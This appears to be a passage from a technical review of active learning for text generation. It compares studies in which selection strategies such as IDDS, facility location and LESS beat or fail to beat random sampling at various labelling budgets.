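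| Zhou and colleagues | The Bible in related languages | About 1,000 | 1.9 ChrF (over no active learning) |
| Azeemi and colleagues | BART and 4.5 million pairs | About 2,000 to 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.9 BLEU |
| Haffari and colleagues, simulated | 5,000 pairs | 5,000 | 0.03 to 0.8 BLEU |
| Chimoto and Bassett | 30,000 pairs | 20,000 | 0.3 to 2.0 BLEU |
| Zhao and colleagues | None, or a first model | 160,000 to 800,000 | 2.5 to 5.6 BLEU, with machine-made pairs |
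| Zeng and colleagues | 200,000 pairs | 100,000 to about a million | 0.75 BLEU on average |
| Caswell and colleagues, pilot | 294 language pairs | Not given | 1.2 ChrF |

Selection gave a consistent improvement with as few as 1,000 lines (Zhou and colleagues) and a clear lead over random sampling with as few as 2,000 sentences (Azeemi and colleagues). Almost nobody has tested smaller budgets, so the positive studies don't contradict the failures at 100 and 500 sentences. They also don't show where between 500 and 2,000 sentences selection begins to help.

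### Weaker models and new subjects

Budget aside, strategies also seem to gain more when the model starts with less relevant knowledge. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments with a model that had already learned to translate French into English. The combined method's lead over the best uncertainty score fell from 1.1–1.6 points without this earlier training to 0.3–0.5 points with it, and the gaps between strategies were generally smaller.

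In the Bible experiments, active learning also helped less when the model was pre-trained. For Frisian, Welsh, Hungarian and Spanish, it added an average of 2.3 ChrF points to a model trained only on Bible translations, compared with 1.1 when Zhou and colleagues started from M2M100, a model pre-trained on 100 languages. The training schedules also differed, but both comparisons support the idea that pre-training leaves less for selection to improve.

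A change of subject can create new gaps even in a well-trained model. Azeemi and colleagues' model had seen millions of sentence pairs, but medical and legal text would still have contained many unfamiliar terms. Haffari and colleagues tested such a change more directly. They translated French proceedings of the European Parliament, starting with 5,000 sentence pairs from either the same source or the Canadian parliament. After 5,000 more sentences, the best selection method beat random sampling by 0.52 BLEU points when the starting data came from the same source and by 0.81 when it came from the Canadian parliament. Selecting the sentences on which the model was least confident worked poorly with the matching data but beat random sampling by 0.63 points with the Canadian data.

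The number of rounds probably matters less. Most of these studies used at least ten, so later selections could reflect what the model had already learned. But Chimoto and Bassett selected all 20,000 Kinyarwanda sentences in a single batch and still beat random sampling by 1.7 points.

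## Other generation tasks in which selection beat random sampling

Outside translation, selection has beaten random sampling with fewer than 200 labels. The most detailed evidence comes from summarization, where a strategy that favours typical documents outperformed random sampling on three datasets. Researchers have also reported gains in instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of requests and responses, but they used far more examples or information that someone starting to annotate would not have.

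### Typical documents unlike those already labelled

In *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2023) used how-to articles, emails with their subject lines as summaries, and scientific papers with their abstracts as summaries. They labelled ten documents per round and mainly trained BART-base, the small model that Azeemi and colleagues later used for translation.

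Their strategy is in-domain diversity sampling (IDDS), which the nine-dataset study later tested as well. It gives a document $x$ the score

$$\text{IDDS}(x)=\lambda\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x'\in U}s(x,x')-(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x'\in L}s(x,x')$$

where $U$ is the unlabelled pool, $L$ is the labelled set and $s$ is the similarity between two documents' vectors. The first average is high for documents that resemble the pool, and the second is high for documents that resemble those already labelled. With $\lambda=0.67$, the first counts twice as much as the second. Here are three invented emails:

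| Email | Similarity to the pool | Similarity to the labelled set | IDDS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting request, like several labelled ones | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Price request, common but not yet labelled | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Horoscope | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

IDDS picks the price request. Core-set selection would probably pick the horoscope, which is the least like anything labelled.

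The vectors come from BERT, which Tsvigun and colleagues trained further on the unlabelled pool. Without this step, IDDS did much worse. They also removed duplicates, since a document with many copies would look typical. The score doesn't use the summaries or the model being trained, so a program can put all the documents in order before anyone writes a summary.

The next table shows by what percentage IDDS beat random sampling on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. If the first set also had ten documents, round 15 corresponds to about 160 labels. PEGASUS is a larger model designed for summarization.

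| Documents and model | First set | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, BART | +48.8% | +11.2% | +5.2% | +4.1% |
| Emails, PEGASUS | −24.8% | +6.9% | +1.6% | +4.8% |
| How-to articles, BART | +6.3% | +1.9% | +3.0% | +2.6% |
| Scientific papers, BART | +8.0% | +12.0% | +8.1% | +9.5% |

These percentages are relative to a low score. For emails with BART, IDDS led by about 6 points out of 100 at the start and about 1 point at round 15. That lead could still save a good deal of labeling. IDDS scored 26.4 with about 60 labels, and interpolating between the published rounds suggests that random sampling needed about 125 to match that. When IDDS had 110 labels, random sampling needed about 150 to match it, so the saving had fallen from about half to about a quarter.

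Tsvigun and colleagues ran each experiment nine times, more than most studies do. But on the emails, IDDS picks the same documents every time, so the nine runs show how much training varies on one selected set, not whether that set was lucky. The first set probably was lucky, because when they changed $\lambda$ from 0.67 to 0.75, the first score fell from 17.8 to 10.8, below random sampling's score of about 12. The same change hardly affected the later rounds, so their smaller leads are more trustworthy than the first round's 48.8 percent.

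### Typicality did most of the work

They also tried each half of the formula alone, using BART on the emails. The random sampling row in this table is calculated from the percentages above.

| Selection rule | First set | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the labelled set ($\lambda=0$) | 9.1 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Random | 12.0 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 27.6 |
| Like the pool ($\lambda=1$) | 16.4 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
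| Both ($\lambda=0.67$) | 17.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

Choosing documents unlike the labelled ones was worse than random sampling throughout, because this rule on its own selects outliers. Choosing typical documents was better than random sampling at first, but this advantage disappeared by round 15. Combining the two rules did best in every column.

This matches the results for image classifiers, where TypiClust also needed both typicality and diversity. The result is some of the most direct evidence that labelling typical examples first can help in text generation, although it comes from one dataset and one small model. It may also slightly overstate how well IDDS works, because the value 0.67 did best on these same emails.

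### Why uncertainty sampling did badly

No uncertainty score beat random sampling on any of the three datasets. Normalized sequence probability (NSP) did worst on the emails. NSP is one minus the inverse of the perplexity of the model's own output.

NSP picked emails whose subject lines nobody could guess from the text. One was a horoscope with the subject "These things are beginning to scare me", and another was a table of gas pipeline volumes. Such pairs teach a model almost nothing about writing subject lines. Tsvigun and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem was.

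They did count repeated summaries, and found that exact repeats made up a third of the first batch that NSP chose and an average of 7.8 percent over all rounds. Random batches had none. Perlitz and colleagues, by contrast, found that uncertainty batches were about as diverse as random ones, perhaps because their datasets contained fewer automatic messages than an email archive does. Removing duplicates first, as IDDS does, might have helped NSP, but it can't explain why IDDS beat random sampling.

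Tsvigun and colleagues suggest that uncertainty sampling works better in translation because a translation is about as long as its source and allows less freedom than a summary. The older translation studies fit this explanation, but Flores and colleagues' results with 100 and 500 sentences do not.

### A newer benchmark below 500 labels

IDDS had no consistent advantage in the nine-dataset study. One possible reason is that FLAN-T5 could attempt each task from a written instruction before it had any labels, while BART had to learn from its first few examples to write a subject line. Typical examples would teach BART the format sooner, which is consistent with how quickly the lead on emails shrank. This explanation doesn't account for the lead on scientific papers, which stayed between 8 and 12 percent.

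Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, compared six strategies with random sampling on a more recent model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Three of them beat random sampling on all four tasks:

- HUDS, which Azeemi and colleagues developed for translation.
- HADAS, which favours texts where the model is likely to make things up.
- Facility location, which chooses a set so that every example in the pool has a similar one in the set.

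Two of the tasks had budgets in the range where selection usually fails. The email experiment stopped at about 140 labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each round added about 75 problems (1 percent of the training set), so the first six rounds stayed below 500. IDDS beat random sampling there too.

The most striking result is on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where random sampling needed more than 12 percent of the training questions to match what the best strategies achieved with 4 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, so these percentages may amount to well over 500 labels.

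If these results hold up, they are the strongest challenge to the negative finding, because they come from a recent model, small budgets and ordinary unlabelled pools. But *ATGen* gives the number of runs only as "several" and plots the results as curves without margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether a lead at 140 labels is larger than the variation between runs.

The same group invented IDDS, so a poor implementation is unlikely to explain its weaker results. They no longer list it among the consistent winners on the emails, where it had first succeeded. They also don't list NSP or the combination of token entropy and DelFy that had worked for translation with hundreds of thousands of sentences.

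They repeated two of the tasks using answers written by DeepSeek-R1, another language model. The three leading strategies still beat random sampling, but GSM8K scores fell by several points under every strategy, probably because some answers were wrong. In these runs, more accurate answers might have helped as much as better selection.

### Choosing every prompt at once

In ordinary active learning, annotators have to wait while the model retrains and scores the pool again. Experimental design avoids this by choosing all the examples at the start, using only the original model. Annotators can then work in parallel, though their answers can't influence what they label next.

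In *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested selection on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a pool of 99,000 prompts from FLAN V2, a mixture of many language tasks. Their best strategy was facility location, which has the same formula as the MaxHerding method Bae and colleagues used on images. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how close two prompts' internal vectors must be for the prompts to count as similar.

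| Labelled prompts | MMLU, random | MMLU, facility location | BBH, random | BBH, facility location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 44.33 | 45.08 | 38.95 | 38.33 |
| 30,000 | 44.91 | 47.12 | 39.42 | 41.12 |
| 45,000 | 45.99 | 47.63 | 39.44 | 41.30 |
| 90,000 | 47.76 | not tested | 40.49 | not tested |

The reported saving of half the annotation cost comes from comparing 45,000 selected prompts with 90,000 random ones. Scores on MMLU (exam questions) are about equal, and scores on BBH (reasoning problems) are slightly higher with the selected set.

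Bhatt and colleagues averaged random sampling over six runs and each strategy over three. At 45,000 prompts, the lead over random sampling is about 3.7 standard errors on MMLU and 2.3 on BBH. Because they tested seven strategies, the best would look good partly by luck. But the lead also held for all four values of $\gamma$ they tried at this budget, so the result is fairly convincing for budgets of this size.

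It provides little evidence about budgets of 500 labels. The smallest budget was 40 times larger, and facility location had its weakest results at that budget, losing to random sampling on BBH. The selected sets also made up between a fifth and nearly half of the pool, compared with 1 to 5 percent in the translation experiments.

Most of the uncertainty scores gave no consistent improvement. Greedy core-set selection scored below random sampling on BBH at all three budgets.

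### Selecting examples that match a known task

In targeted instruction selection, the instructions already have responses, and the aim is to find the few in a huge collection that will help most with one particular task. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared methods for doing this with budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples. They selected from about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, a mixture of instruction data, and their main model was again Llama 2.

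The most successful method at low budgets had two parts. One part, called LESS, measures similarity by how training on an example would change the model. It first trains the model briefly on 10,000 labelled examples from the pool and saves four versions along the way. For a sample query $q$ from the target task and a candidate $z$ from the pool, the similarity is then

$$\text{sim}(q,z)=\sum_{t=1}^{4}\bar\eta_t\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t;q),\ \Gamma(\theta_t;z)\big)$$

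Here $\theta_t$ is the $t$-th saved version of the model, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, $\Gamma$ is the update that training on the candidate would produce, and $\bar\eta_t$ is a weight based on the learning rate. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the query's gradient were (1, 2). A candidate with the update (2, 4) points the same way and has a cosine of 1, so training on it should improve the answer to the query. A candidate with the update (2, −1) has a cosine of 0 and should make no difference. A candidate with the update (−1, −2) should make the answer worse.

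The other part, greedy round-robin selection, lets each query in turn take the most similar candidate that is still available. Suppose there are two queries, four candidates and a budget of two:

| Query | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Round-robin selection takes candidates 1 and 3. Taking the candidates with the highest similarity to any query would give 1 and 2, leaving no candidate for geometry. That simpler rule did consistently worse in the experiments.

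With three runs per method, LESS with round-robin selection clearly beat the other similarity measures on three of the five tasks. Random sampling often lost to targeted selection at low budgets, but matched or beat it on several tasks as the budgets grew. LESS's advantage also depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, two similarity measures that need less compute often matched or beat LESS on three tasks, and no selection rule did best overall.

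They offer a theorem to explain why the gains shrink. It limits how much the best-matched set of $B$ examples can improve on a random one, and the leading term that depends on the budget is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples multiplies this term by

$$20^{-1/8192}\approx 0.9996$$

That is almost no change. Nayak and colleagues point out that the effective number of dimensions may be much lower, but the theorem as stated doesn't account for the shrinking gains.

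A simpler explanation is that the pool runs out of relevant examples. Suppose about 4,000 examples, or 2 percent of the pool, are relevant to the task. A random sample of 500 contains about 10 of them, while a perfect selection contains 500. If the sample size grows to 10,000, the random sample contains about 200, but the selected set can't contain more than 4,000. The advantage falls from 50 times as many relevant examples to 20 times as many, and the random sample may already contain enough.

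The result doesn't carry over directly to active learning for translation, because every sentence in the pool already belongs to the task and there are no irrelevant tasks to filter out.

The method also uses information that ordinary active learning lacks. It starts with 8 to 81 solved examples from the target task, and it needs the response to every candidate to compute that candidate's gradient. The initial training alone uses 10,000 of those responses, which would cost about €80,000 at the French translation price of about €8 a segment.

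Part of the idea might still be useful before annotation. People often know what kind of inputs their model will receive, even when they have no answers for them, so they could use an ordinary sentence encoder to find similar inputs in the pool. EPIG similarly uses target inputs to decide which labels would be informative. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, subsets chosen without gradients often beat random sampling at low budgets. But the vectors used to choose those subsets included the responses, so a version that uses only the inputs would need its own test.

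### Conditions that went with success

| Study | Labels | Runs of each strategy | Information beyond an unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsvigun and colleagues, IDDS | About 10 to 160 | 9 | None |
| *ATGen*, emails | Up to about 140 | "Several" | None |
| *ATGen*, GSM8K | About 75 to 1,000 | "Several" | None |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 20,000 to 45,000 | 3 | None |
| Nayak and colleagues | 500 to 10,000 | 3 | Solved target examples and a labelled pool |

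Selection can beat random sampling without extra information, as it did in most of these studies. The winning rules more commonly shared a preference for examples that resembled either the pool (IDDS and facility location) or the target task (LESS). Rules based only on uncertainty, or only on distance from the labelled set, mostly failed in the same experiments. HUDS and HADAS are exceptions to the preference for resemblance, since HUDS favours uncertain and unusual texts and HADAS favours texts that the model handles badly.

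The starting model and the pool may matter too. BART had no training in following instructions, and the pools for instruction tuning mixed many tasks, so in both cases a random sample left more room for improvement. But four strategies also beat random sampling with Qwen3, a capable model, on GSM8K, a single task. These studies differ in too many ways to show which condition allowed selection to beat random sampling.

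None of the six strategies that Flores and colleagues tested on translation was designed to choose sentences that represent the pool. DelFy comes closest, but its penalties soon push it towards new vocabulary. Flores and colleagues' negative result doesn't rule out that IDDS or facility location could beat random sampling on translation. Both select examples using only the source sentences, so adding them to the experiment would require no new translations.
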